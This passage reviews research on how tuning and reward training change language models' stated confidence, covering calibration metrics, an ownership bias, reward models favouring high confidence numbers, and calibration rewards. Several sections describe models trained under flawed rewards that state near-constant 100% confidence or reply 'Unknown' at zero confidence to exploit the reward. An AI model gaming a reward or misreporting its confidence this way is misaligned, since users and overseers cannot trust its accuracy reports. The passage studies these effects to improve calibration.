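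Tuning worsened the calibration of stated confidence in all six models. The chat format worsened it further in four, made no difference in Gemma 3 4B, and improved it in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B, the format worsened calibration more than the change in weights did.

These ECEs look much worse than those in earlier sections, mainly because the models rated every option. Only one option in four is right, so a model that always replied 100% would have an ECE of 0.75. The Brier score of a constant reply is the square of its ECE plus 0.1875, the uncertainty term when a quarter of the options are right. A constant 96.3% would give an ECE of 0.713 and a Brier score of 0.696, and Gemma 3 4B with its chat format scored 0.713 and 0.695. Gemma 3 27B matches a constant 92.7% equally well, with a Brier score of 0.646. Both models seem to have given nearly the same high rating to right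 and wrong options.

Llama 3.1 70B is the exception. A constant reply with the same ECE (0.414) would have a Brier score of 0.359, but the model's was 0.250. Its ratings were much too high on average, but they distinguished right options from wrong ones.

Two details limit how far these results apply to ordinary use. The printed accuracies are nearly all multiples of 1/285, which suggests a sample of about five questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The stated percentages are also not what the models would have written. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues computed the log-probability of every whole percentage and subtracted its log-probability in a neutral prompt without the question. They then took the percentage with the highest result:

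$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{x \in \{0,\dots,100\}} \big[\log P(x \mid \text{question, answer}) - \log P(x \mid \text{neutral prompt})\big]$$

This picks the number whose probability the question raises by the largest ratio. If a question raises the probability of 95 from 40% to 50%, and that of 37 from 0.01% to 0.02%, the method returns 37. The correction is meant to keep short labels from being chosen because they are short, but it also removes a model's general tendency to produce particular numerals, which is part of how it uses the scale. The study is therefore better evidence about the level of confidence than about clustering on round numbers.

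### The effect of owning the answer

Stated confidence was on average 18.1 percentage points higher when the prompt presented an answer as the model's own than when it presented the same answer as the user's (last column of the table). The difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B. It also appeared on GSM8K (10.1 points on average), TruthfulQA (8.0) and MMLU questions without listed options (16.5), and for GPT-5.2 on MMLU (11.2). A tendency to agree with users would instead have raised confidence in the answers presented as the user's.

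Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias and recommend moving the answer into the user's message before asking for confidence. Their two printed prompts differ in wording as well as in the position of the answer, although the researchers describe position as the only difference. One prompt uses "your answer" and the other uses "the answer", and the instruction before the question also changes. Some of the effect may come from these differences in wording.

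It is also unclear whether the change makes confidence more informative. Average ECE fell by 17.9 percentage points, almost exactly as much as average confidence did. If a model's confidence ratings are far too high, subtracting 18 points from each one would lower ECE by about as much. The paper does not report AUROC, and its plots show no clear separation between right and wrong answers.

Still, the effect matters when comparing checkpoints. A base model has no chat format, so it has no built-in way to separate its own messages from a user's. If researchers ask a tuned model about "your answer" in a chat but show a base model the same answer in plain text, any difference they measure may reflect whom the answer is attributed to as well as the training.

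### When tuning improves calibration

Proskurina and colleagues found that tuning can also improve the calibration of stated confidence. They tested three base models and their instruction-tuned versions on three multiple-choice tests. They took the option with the highest likelihood as each model's answer, then used a separate prompt to ask for the probability, between 0 and 1, that this answer was correct. They constrained the output so that every reply was readable. The table gives percentages before and after tuning.

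| Model | Test | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Stated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Easy | 80.6 → 81.6 | 49.6 → 60.4 | 35.3 → 22.8 |
| | MMLU | 71.8 → 71.7 | 59.8 → 68.7 | 40.8 → 29.8 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 85.2 → 82.5 | 27.4 → 39.0 | 59.1 → 47.0 |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Easy | 80.1 → 83.4 | 76.6 → 93.8 | 10.8 → 11.9 |
| | MMLU | 59.6 → 59.7 | 84.9 → 91.5 | 36.6 → 35.4 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 57.4 → 69.2 | 47.9 → 92.2 | 24.9 → 27.6 |
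| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Easy | 82.2 → 82.2 | 49.2 → 90.4 | 33.0 → 8.5 |
| | MMLU | 64.1 → 68.4 | 48.2 → 91.8 | 16.6 → 23.7 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 70.8 → 75.9 | 46.8 → 91.1 | 24.0 → 15.9 |

Average stated confidence rose in all nine cases, but ECE fell in six of them. The clearest case is Llama on ARC-Easy, where accuracy did not change. The base model was underconfident by 33 points, and the tuned model was overconfident by only 8.

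Tuning appears to have moved Llama's stated confidence from one fixed level to another. The base model's average confidence was between 47% and 49% on all three tests, although its accuracy ranged from 64% to 82%. The tuned model's average confidence was between 90% and 92%, and it was highest on MMLU, where the model was least accurate. A move from 48% to 91% brings average confidence closer to accuracy whenever accuracy is above about 70%, the midpoint. Llama's accuracy was above that on ARC-Easy and CommonsenseQA, where its ECE fell, and below it on MMLU, where its ECE rose. The improvement on the first two tests therefore does not mean that the tuned model could judge its answers better.

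The base Llama model was more likely writing numbers near the middle of the scale than splitting its answers between 0 and 1. On ARC-Easy, its ECE equaled the difference between its average confidence and its accuracy, which can happen only if no group of answers was noticeably overconfident. If it had written 0 for half its answers and 1 for the rest, its ECE would have been larger, unless almost all its answers at 1 were right. Since 0.5 is an obvious default when a prompt asks for a number between 0 and 1, the model's apparent underconfidence may not have reflected any estimate of its chances of being right.

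The other two models show that confidence is not always moderate before tuning or high after it. The base Mistral already averaged 85% confidence on MMLU, with 60% accuracy. The tuned Qwen averaged only 39% confidence on CommonsenseQA, although it answered 82.5% of the questions correctly. But Cacioli found that Qwen2.5 models of two sizes stated 95% confidence or more after most trivia answers, so how the models are asked for their confidence probably matters a great deal in this family.

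After tuning, the ECE of the models' confidence based on token probabilities rose in all nine cases, from an average of 4.9 percentage points to 13.2, while the average ECE of their stated confidence fell from 31.2 to 24.7. Stated confidence was still worse calibrated in nearly every case. However, a study of token probabilities alone would have led to the wrong conclusion that tuning made stated confidence less calibrated.

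The apparent conflict with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues comes from which answers the model is asked to rate. Suppose tuning raises a model's stated confidence from a constant 48% to a constant 91%. If the model rates only its own answers and 82% of them are right, ECE improves from 0.34 to 0.09. If it rates all four options, of which a quarter are right, ECE worsens from 0.23 to 0.66. In both studies, stated confidence is higher after tuning.

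### What else differs between checkpoints

A base model may not reply when asked for its confidence, as happened in Cacioli's early checks. Researchers get around this in various ways, each of which changes the measurement. Proskurina and colleagues forced the model to produce a number, even if it would normally have continued the text in some other way. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored all 101 percentages instead of having the model write one. Leng and colleagues, whose models had all been through SFT, retried up to ten times and then added the word "Confidence:" for the model to complete. In the rare cases that still failed, they filled in the model's most common rating. If many replies were missing, filling them in this way would by itself narrow the distribution.

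Worked examples can also reduce missing replies, but a base model may copy the numbers in them. Using the same examples for both checkpoints helps only if both are equally likely to copy the numbers, and a tuned model may be less influenced by them. A better check is to change the numbers in the examples and see whether the replies change to match.

Worked examples in the prompt can also confound a comparison that does not use stated confidence numbers. *The Alignment Paradox* tried to separate the effect of the weights from that of the chat format by counting wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. The paper describes the plain prompt as identical for its base and tuned models, but in the printed prompts the base models get two worked examples and the tuned models get none. The counts, out of 22,267 questions, were as follows.

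| Model | Base, with examples | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

The chat format added more confident errors than the change from base to tuned model for LLaMA (529 against 90) and Qwen (546 against 286), and nearly as many for Mistral (766 against 801). The paper's conclusion that the weights account for most of the increase is therefore barely true for Mistral and not true for the other two. The change from base to tuned model also removes the examples, so even the errors added at that step cannot be attributed to the weights alone.

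A model's answers also change between checkpoints, so overconfidence can fall because accuracy rises while stated confidence stays the same. For example, when Leng and colleagues let their Llama model reason before answering GSM8K questions, PPO raised its accuracy from 55% to 74% and lowered its ECE from 0.437 to 0.257. Adding accuracy and ECE suggests that the model's average confidence was between 98% and 100% both before and after PPO.

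Restricting the analysis to questions that both checkpoints answer identically would remove this problem, but would leave out the questions where tuning changed the answer. Proskurina and colleagues had enough data to do this, since each model gave the same answer before and after tuning on at least 904 of 1,200 CommonsenseQA questions, but they used this subset only to compare the wording of the models' explanations. Another solution is to have each checkpoint rate both its own answers and the other checkpoint's. The all-options design of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues is similar because every checkpoint rates the same set of answers. Its drawback is that the model would not have given most of those answers.

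### Following the training stage by stage

None of the three studies that compare stated confidence isolates the effect of SFT on a base model. Leng and colleagues start from SFT models, while the other two compare base models directly with released chat models.

The studies that track models through each tuning stage measure token probabilities. For the Tülu 3 series, *The Alignment Paradox* reports how many answers had an average token probability of at least 0.95. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of those answers that were wrong. For a calibrated model, that share should be no more than 5%.

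| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Error rate among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.28% | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% | 12% |
| Final model | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13% |

On these figures, SFT doubled the error rate among confident answers before preference tuning began. DPO then raised it by almost 50%, and the final reinforcement learning stage added little. If stated confidence changed in the same way, a comparison between base and chat models would attribute substantial changes caused by SFT to preference tuning. The data do not show that it did, and the results of Proskurina and colleagues give reason to doubt it.

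The exact sizes are also uncertain because the paper's results are inconsistent. One table lists the base Mistral-7B's overall accuracy as 52.3%, but that figure should fall between the model's accuracies on the two datasets that make up the total, which another table lists as 28.5% and 45.1%.

A second series in the same paper shows how a change in style can distort this kind of measurement. In the Zephyr models, built on Mistral-7B, confident errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The count fell after SFT because the model began answering in sentences of around ten tokens instead of three, not because it became less confident. Words such as "the official" have many plausible alternatives, which lowers the average token probability. Entropy at the first token of the answer fell at both steps, from 3.15 to 1.98 and then to 0.70.

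*Know When You're Wrong* allows a more controlled comparison because it trained three copies of Qwen3-4B by different methods on the same data, for 1,600 steps each. All three started from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. The paper measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label, or the probability of "Yes" when the model judged its own answer, so these results also concern token probabilities.

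| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

DPO and GRPO did worse than SFT, but both lowered ECE compared with the starting model. The paper attributes this to higher accuracy. AUROC barely changed after GRPO and fell after DPO, which supports that explanation. The strong result for SFT does not generalize to the SFT that turns a base model into an assistant, because the paper's SFT trained the model on the skill being tested. The training data covered all seven test tasks, including versions in which the model judged whether its own answers were right.

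Which of two checkpoints ranks higher could also depend on whether researchers measure confidence early or late in a reply. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) measured it before, during and after a model's written reasoning. After reinforcement learning, confidence became informative only once the model had settled on a line of reasoning. After on-policy distillation, in which a model generates outputs and learns from a stronger model's judgements of them, confidence was useful early on but could later become inversely related to correctness.

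*LoVeC* (2025) is a rare controlled comparison of stated confidence. It trained models with SFT, DPO or GRPO to write a confidence score alongside the claims in long answers, and examined the probabilities of the possible scores. After GRPO, these probabilities followed a clear numerical order around the predicted score, with neighbouring scores the most likely alternatives. The order was only partial after DPO and almost absent after SFT. The GRPO reward explicitly favoured confidence that matched the facts, which ordinary preference tuning does not. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to treat confidence scores as points on a scale. The damage seen elsewhere is more likely to come from what the reward favours than from the use of rewards itself.

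## How reward training raises stated confidence and keeps it narrow

The reward model used in preference tuning learns its scores from pairs of chosen and rejected responses, usually with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R(\text{chosen}) - R(\text{rejected})\big)$$

where $R$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Leng and colleagues point out that these pairs generally contain no requests for a confidence number and no replies that give one. The reward model therefore never learns what "Confidence: 9" should be worth, and its treatment of such numbers has to carry over from other things the judges liked.

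### High numbers get higher scores

Leng and colleagues used RewardBench to test how reward models treat confidence scores. Each prompt in RewardBench comes with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") response. They extended each prompt to ask for a confidence score from 0 to 10. They then appended a random score to each finished response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low, so the score was unrelated to the response's quality.

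With no confidence numbers attached, the reward models mostly scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one. When the chosen response had a low number and the rejected one a high number, the rejected response scored higher much more often. In the other two conditions, only the number differed between two copies of the same text, and the copy with the high number consistently scored higher, whether the text was a chosen response or a rejected one. Every reward model tested showed this preference, though to varying degrees. The preference was weaker without the prompt asking for confidence, but did not disappear.

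It is reasonable for a reward model to score high confidence above low confidence after a good response, so the evidence of a fault comes from rejected responses. But a rejected response is only worse than the alternative, and may still be correct. A reward model might also mark down a fluent, assured answer followed by "Confidence: 2" because the low score contradicts the answer's tone. The test compares scores of 0–3 with scores of 7–10, so it does not show whether reward models prefer 10 to 8, or 95 to 93.

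Reward models have a similar preference when uncertainty is expressed in words. *One Bias After Another* (2026) added expressions of uncertainty before answers and found that every reward model tested scored blunt wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces this penalty to human raters, citing studies in which raters disliked expressions of uncertainty and noticed fewer factual errors in assertive text.

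### What happens when training includes the numbers

In their standard PPO run, Leng and colleagues used prompts with no request for confidence, so the reward model's preference for high confidence scores could not affect training directly. That may be why average stated confidence rose so little. A second run kept the same reward model but added the request for confidence to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. Leng and colleagues treat this run as a control for their remedies, but it is also the most direct test of the mechanism. The table gives ECE and then AUROC for Llama-3-8B answering without reasoning first. The last two columns show the remedies, which are explained below.

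| Dataset | PPO, no requests | PPO, with requests | Retrained reward model | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.884 / 0.502 | 0.895 / 0.500 | 0.839 / 0.570 | 0.803 / 0.534 |
| SciQ | 0.068 / 0.651 | 0.096 / 0.505 | 0.027 / 0.612 | 0.032 / 0.589 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.173 / 0.582 | 0.222 / 0.511 | 0.121 / 0.557 | 0.046 / 0.584 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.425 / 0.544 | 0.548 / 0.525 | 0.399 / 0.581 | 0.349 / 0.486 |
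| Object counting | 0.508 / 0.499 | 0.497 / 0.500 | 0.479 / 0.523 | 0.441 / 0.531 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.408 / 0.494 | 0.495 / 0.498 | 0.385 / 0.493 | 0.332 / 0.526 |

A model that writes 10 after every answer has an AUROC of 0.5 and an ECE equal to its error rate. With requests for confidence in the training prompts, the Llama model matched both figures on GSM8K and object counting, and came very close on SciQ. On CommonsenseQA, its ECE was 0.222 and its error rate was 0.225. The language model therefore learned to write 10 almost every time once the reward model had confidence numbers to score.

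The effect was much smaller for Mistral-7B, where adding the requests raised the sum of ECE and accuracy by less than 1.5 points on every dataset. Mistral's training used a fifth of Llama's learning rate and penalized moving away from the SFT model five times as strongly, which may explain the difference.

### Two remedies

The first remedy retrains the reward model on the kind of responses used in the test, with random high and low numbers attached:

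$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(R(\text{chosen, high}) - R(\text{chosen, low})\big) - \log\sigma\big(R(\text{rejected, low}) - R(\text{rejected, high})\big)$$

This teaches it to prefer high confidence after chosen responses and low confidence after rejected ones.

The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during PPO. The training program removes the confidence number from the response, gets a score $\hat{r}$ for the rest, and compares it with a running average $\Delta$ of recent scores. With the stated confidence $s$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward is

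$$r = \hat{r} + w(\hat{r} - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

Leng and colleagues set $w$ to 2. If the running average is also 2, an answer that scores 3 earns 4 with full confidence, and an answer that scores 1 earns 0. With no confidence, either answer earns 2.

Both remedies lowered ECE on all six datasets, compared with either PPO run. Compared with PPO that included the requests, each also raised AUROC on five of the six, mostly by preventing the collapse to a constant 10. Compared with standard PPO, the retrained reward model raised AUROC on three datasets and lowered it on three, while the adjusted reward raised it on four and lowered it on two. The paper's claim that both methods consistently raise AUROC is therefore too strong. The remedies mainly lowered the stated confidence. On TruthfulQA, for example, the number that stood out in the model's token probabilities was 10 after standard PPO and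 9 with the retrained reward model.

The adjusted reward should not be expected to produce calibrated numbers, because it is linear in $s$. The best choice is therefore always one end of the scale, 1 if the answer's expected score is above average and 0 otherwise. A model with a 70% chance of being one point above average and a 30% chance of being one point below would earn most by writing 10, not 7. The reward also compares the answer with the average score, which does not measure correctness.

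The running average is essential. When Leng and colleagues fixed $\Delta$ at its starting value, ECE on CommonsenseQA rose from 0.046 to 0.225, and the GSM8K figures again matched those of a model that always writes 10. This is probably because PPO raises the scores during training, so nearly every answer scores above a fixed threshold and high confidence is nearly always rewarded.

A version for DPO adds the same two comparisons of high and low confidence to the usual DPO loss. For Mistral-7B answering without reasoning, it raised AUROC on all six datasets, lowered ECE on five, and spread the ratings more widely. On TruthfulQA, ECE fell from 0.291 to 0.104. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs lowered it to 0.212, so part of the drop came from training on more data.

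### Rewarding calibration directly

If a program can check the answers, no reward model is needed. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined a reward for correctness with the Brier score:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

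$$p - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The best confidence to state is therefore $p$, and with that choice the reward is $p^2$, so a more accurate answer always earns more.

Damani and colleagues trained the base Qwen2.5-7B model on a modified version of HotpotQA, a dataset of questions to be answered from supplied paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions.

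| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Trained for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Trained for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

The model trained only for correctness has an error rate, ECE and Brier score of 0.37. It must have written 100% after practically every answer, although its training did not involve stating confidence. A reward can therefore affect stated confidence without scoring it. The base model was already close to this level of confidence, since its accuracy and ECE allow an average as high as 93%.

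### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

The correctness term in this reward is not optional. With the Brier score alone, a model that states an honest 80% can expect a reward of −0.16, while one that gives an answer certain to be wrong and states 0% gets zero, the highest reward possible. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this problem. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer at confidence $c$ and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. Honest confidence must earn the most at every $p$, and the resulting reward,

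$$E(p) = p\,f(p) + (1-p)\,g(p)$$

must rise with $p$, so that a better chance of being right always pays.

Doubling the weight of the Brier term breaks the second condition. The expected reward for honest confidence becomes $p - 2p(1-p)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.3$, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets zero. With a logarithmic score added to the correctness reward at full weight, giving up in this way has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is below about 65%.

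Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with these rewards. The table shows its accuracy on their own modified version of HotpotQA, by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
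| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the weight reduced the number of right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. Some of the model's replies were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. A model that replies this way to almost every question has an excellent ECE, since its confidence and accuracy are both near zero. The same flawed reward reduced accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, but barely lowered it on BigMath.

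The adjusted reward for PPO has a related limit. For an answer with zero confidence, it equals $(1 - w/2)\,\hat{r} + (w/2)\,\Delta$. At $w = 2$ the reward is $\Delta$ regardless of the answer's quality, and at any higher $w$ a worse answer would get a higher reward. Leng and colleagues were therefore already using the largest safe value. In their tests, raising $w$ from 0.5 to 2 improved calibration but lowered the model's score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, from 14.7 to 13.7.

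Logarithmic rewards can still work if training keeps them from affecting the answers. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) used one to train stated confidence and reported better calibration, including on tasks not used in training. Wang and colleagues applied this method to a model already trained for correctness, tuning only its confidence, and accuracy did not fall.

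### Why a common number stays common

Even a well-designed reward can only act on numbers the model actually writes. Wang and colleagues derived how this affects learning. Suppose the model chooses among values $c_1, \dots, c_K$ with probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$, which it computes from raw scores $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$. If $u_i$ is the expected reward for value $c_i$ and $J$ is the average reward over all values, then training changes each raw score in proportion to

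$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

A value that the model rarely writes therefore gets a weak push, however good it is.

Take a question that the model answers correctly 60% of the time, and suppose it only ever writes 0.95 or 0.60. Under the Brier reward, 0.95 earns $-(0.24 + 0.35^2) = -0.3625$ on average and 0.60 earns −0.24, a difference of 0.1225. With two values, the push towards 0.60 is this difference times both probabilities:

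- if the model writes each value half the time: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1225 = 0.0306
- if it writes 0.95 in 98% of replies: 0.98 × 0.02 × 0.1225 = 0.0024

The gradient is about 13 times weaker in the second case, but it still points in the right direction, so the model changes slowly. If training followed this gradient in small, equal steps, getting from 2% to 20% would take nearly nine tenths of the time needed to get from 2% to 50%.

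In practice, the model learns from sampled replies. Wang and colleagues generated eight replies per question at each step, and in the example there is an 85% chance that all eight would state a confidence of 0.95. Training then couldn't compare 0.95 with any other stated confidence on that question.

The same equation applies when the reward favours high numbers. If 10 is already the most common rating and the reward model also scores it highly, training raises the raw score for 10 sharply from the start. It would raise the raw score for a rare 4 only slightly, even if 4 earned a better reward.

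The result is an incomplete account of real training. It treats each context separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them, so learning to write 0.60 after one question may help it do so after others. Common optimisers also rescale small gradients, which could offset some of the loss. The equation explains why a narrow set of numbers persists, but not where it came from.

### What training with a calibration reward does

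Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with three calibration rewards, including the one from Damani and colleagues. During training, ECE improved from 0.238–0.258 to 0.078–0.142, but AUROC worsened from 0.708–0.735 to 0.641–0.680. The eight replies to each question contained fewer than 5.3 distinct confidence values on average. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model only moved probability among a few frequently used numbers until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

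The reward from Damani and colleagues looks better on separate test questions, where it raised AUROC from 0.719 to 0.824 on mathematics and from 0.657 to 0.694 on general reasoning. Training used only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. If the training curves come from those questions, they leave out the very easy and very hard ones, where confidence is most useful for telling right answers from wrong. Five distinct confidence values in eight replies is also far from the extreme case in the worked example, although the values may all have been high.

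Damani and colleagues' base model is another reason not to treat poor initial calibration as a barrier to improvement. Before training, its stated confidence was a poor guide to correctness, but calibration rewards alone lowered its ECE to 0.03.

### Broadening the numbers first

The remedy from Wang and colleagues is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 answers to each question and replaced the confidence in each answer with

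$$c^* = 0.5\,q + 0.5\,z$$

where $q$ is the share of the 50 that were right. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 0.80 and its wrong ones 0.30, which average out to 0.60. Across all questions, wrong answers always get less than 0.50 and right ones more.

The team drew 349 examples for each of 100 target values. Most targets were exactly 0 or 1, so training on all the examples would have replaced one narrow distribution of stated confidence with another. The model learned to write confidence from both right and wrong answers, but learned reasoning only from the right ones.

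The table gives averages over eight mathematics tests and eight general ones. The calibration reward is the one from Damani and colleagues.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Correctness reward | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| Balanced fine-tuning | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
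| Calibration reward | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Balanced fine-tuning, then calibration reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Adding the fine-tuning stage improved average ECE and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods tested. It also greatly widened the spread of stated confidence. On the mathematics tests, the three most common confidence values made up 68% of replies with the calibration reward alone, but 21% with fine-tuning first. The effective number of values rose from 6.9 to 49.4.

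Most of that extra spread does not seem to carry information. On the general tests, the effective number of values rose from 7 to 73, but AUROC rose by only 0.02. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning on unbalanced targets left only 3.3 effective values, compared with 29.9 after balancing, yet the unbalanced version had a slightly higher AUROC (0.817 against 0.799) and a slightly better Brier score. That experiment stopped before reinforcement learning, so it does not show whether a broad start helps the later stage. The gains in the table could come from the breadth of the targets or from the calibration the model learns from them.

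The balanced targets also made the model badly underconfident on easy problems, because they average about 0.5 whatever the model's accuracy. Fine-tuning alone raised its ECE on GSM8K from 0.034 to 0.306, with accuracy still near 95%. The calibration reward then corrected this, lowering ECE to 0.028.

### Evidence about cause

These experiments change the reward and measure the effect on stated confidence, so they are stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of two released models. Adding requests for confidence to PPO training pushed Llama's ratings to a near-constant 10, and correcting the reward brought them down again. Tan and colleagues designed a series of rewards that penalise overconfidence more and more heavily relative to underconfidence. With the same starting model and questions, heavier penalties on overconfidence tended to produce lower confidence relative to accuracy.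 This held for three models, apart from one run with many malformed replies.

Reward training can therefore cause models to state high confidence within a narrow range. It is less clear how much of the saturation in commercial models comes from reward training, because developers rarely say whether their training prompts ask for confidence. Some models, such as the Llama SFT model on GSM8K, also stated high confidence before any reward training.

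The remedies are even weaker evidence about whether ordinary tuning leaves a model's estimate of its own accuracy intact. Calibration training raises AUROC, but it uses thousands of questions with known answers, so the model could be learning to recognise its mistakes for the first time rather than recovering an earlier estimate. The balanced fine-tuning, which used only mathematics problems, raised AUROC on mathematics and lowered it elsewhere, which looks more like learning a new skill than recovering a general one.

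A result from Damani and colleagues suggests that after reward training, a model retains some information about whether its answers are right. Their model trained only for correctness stated 100% confidence almost every time, but the average probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, higher than the 0.69 for stated confidence after calibration training. This result doesn't show whether the model could have used that information when stating its confidence. One way to test that would be to give the checkpoints before and after preference tuning the same small amount of confidence training, and compare how quickly each learns to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

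## Response styles in questionnaires compared with stated confidence

People's answers to questionnaires also depend on more than the question. Some people agree with almost any statement, some prefer the ends of the scale, and nearly everyone rounds. Survey researchers call these habits *response styles* and have ways to separate them from what people think. If a tuned model's confidence ratings of 95 reflect a similar habit, the same methods might separate how it uses the scale from its estimate of its own accuracy.

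### Four habits and how to detect them

*Acquiescence* is a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it claims. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of around 10% for the size of the effect in people. Researchers detect it with statements that have opposite meanings, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". The first is *forward-keyed*, because agreeing with it raises a person's score for neuroticism, and the second is *reverse-keyed*. Someone who agrees with both is probably not responding to their content. If $\bar{F}$ and $\bar{R}$ are a person's average answers to the two kinds of statement, on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 1 (agree), the balanced acquiescence index is

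$$A = \frac{\bar{F} + \bar{R}}{2} - 0.5$$

A person who fully agrees with every forward statement and fully disagrees with every reversed one scores 0. A person who answers 0.75 to everything scores 0.25.

*Extreme responding* is a preference for the ends of the scale, and *midpoint responding* is a preference for the middle. The usual measures are the shares of answers at the ends and at the middle. Someone who used a five-point scale evenly would give 40% of answers at the ends and 20% in the middle. These shares are weak evidence of response style if all the questions are about one subject, since a person with strong views on it has good reason to choose the ends.

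*Rounding* means giving a coarser number than the scale allows. The last digits of many answers can reveal it, but a single 70 can't, because the person may mean exactly 70. In *The visual analog rating scale of health-related quality of life*, 89% of people's ratings of their own health ended in 0, 9% in 5 and 2% in any other digit. If all last digits were equally common, these shares would be 10%, 10% and 80%.

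### How people state probabilities

The closest human counterpart to stated confidence comes from the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans that has run every two years since 1992. It asks people to estimate the chance, from 0 to 100, of events such as living to 75, leaving an inheritance or losing their job. In the instructions, 0 means no chance and 100 means certain, much like in the prompts for models.

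Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, studied rounding in the 2006 survey. They looked at each person's answers to all the probability questions together, because someone who gives only multiples of ten probably rounds to tens. The survey had 38 such questions, but people skipped those that did not apply and typically faced a little over 20. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, give the following breakdown of the 17,191 respondents by their most precise answers.

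| Finest answers given | Share of people |
|---|---|
| No answers at all | 2.5% |
| Only 0 and 100 | 1.9% |
| Only 0, 50 and 100 | 2.3% |
| Other multiples of ten | 26.3% |
| Other multiples of five | 51.3% |
| At least one answer of 1–4 or 96–99 | 11.7% |
| At least one other non-round number | 3.9% |

About 82% of people therefore answered only in multiples of five.

Manski and Molinari treat each answer as an interval whose width depends on how the person rounds. Ying (2017), in a replication also titled *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, gives the rules for setting the width. An answer of 50 stands for 47.5 to 52.5 if the person uses multiples of five, 45 to 55 if they use only multiples of ten, and 25 to 75 if they use only 0, 50 and 100. The method assumes that people have a more exact belief than they report and round it to the nearest number they are willing to use.

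Giustinelli and colleagues then pooled seven surveys from 2002 to 2014, which gave them an average of 107 answers per person. About half the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the centre, and only about 5% did the opposite. A typical respondent might say 2 or 97 but never 48. Rounding was also fairly stable over time. From one survey to the next, about 80% of people stayed in the same row of the table or moved to a neighbouring one.

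By this measure, people round at least as much as models do. When people were asked about their chance of living to 75, 98.5% of those who gave a number chose a multiple of five, compared with 89–97% of replies from Dai and Wang's models. But people and models prefer different round numbers. Responses of 50 alone made up 22% of people's responses to that question, whereas tuned models rarely state a confidence that low.

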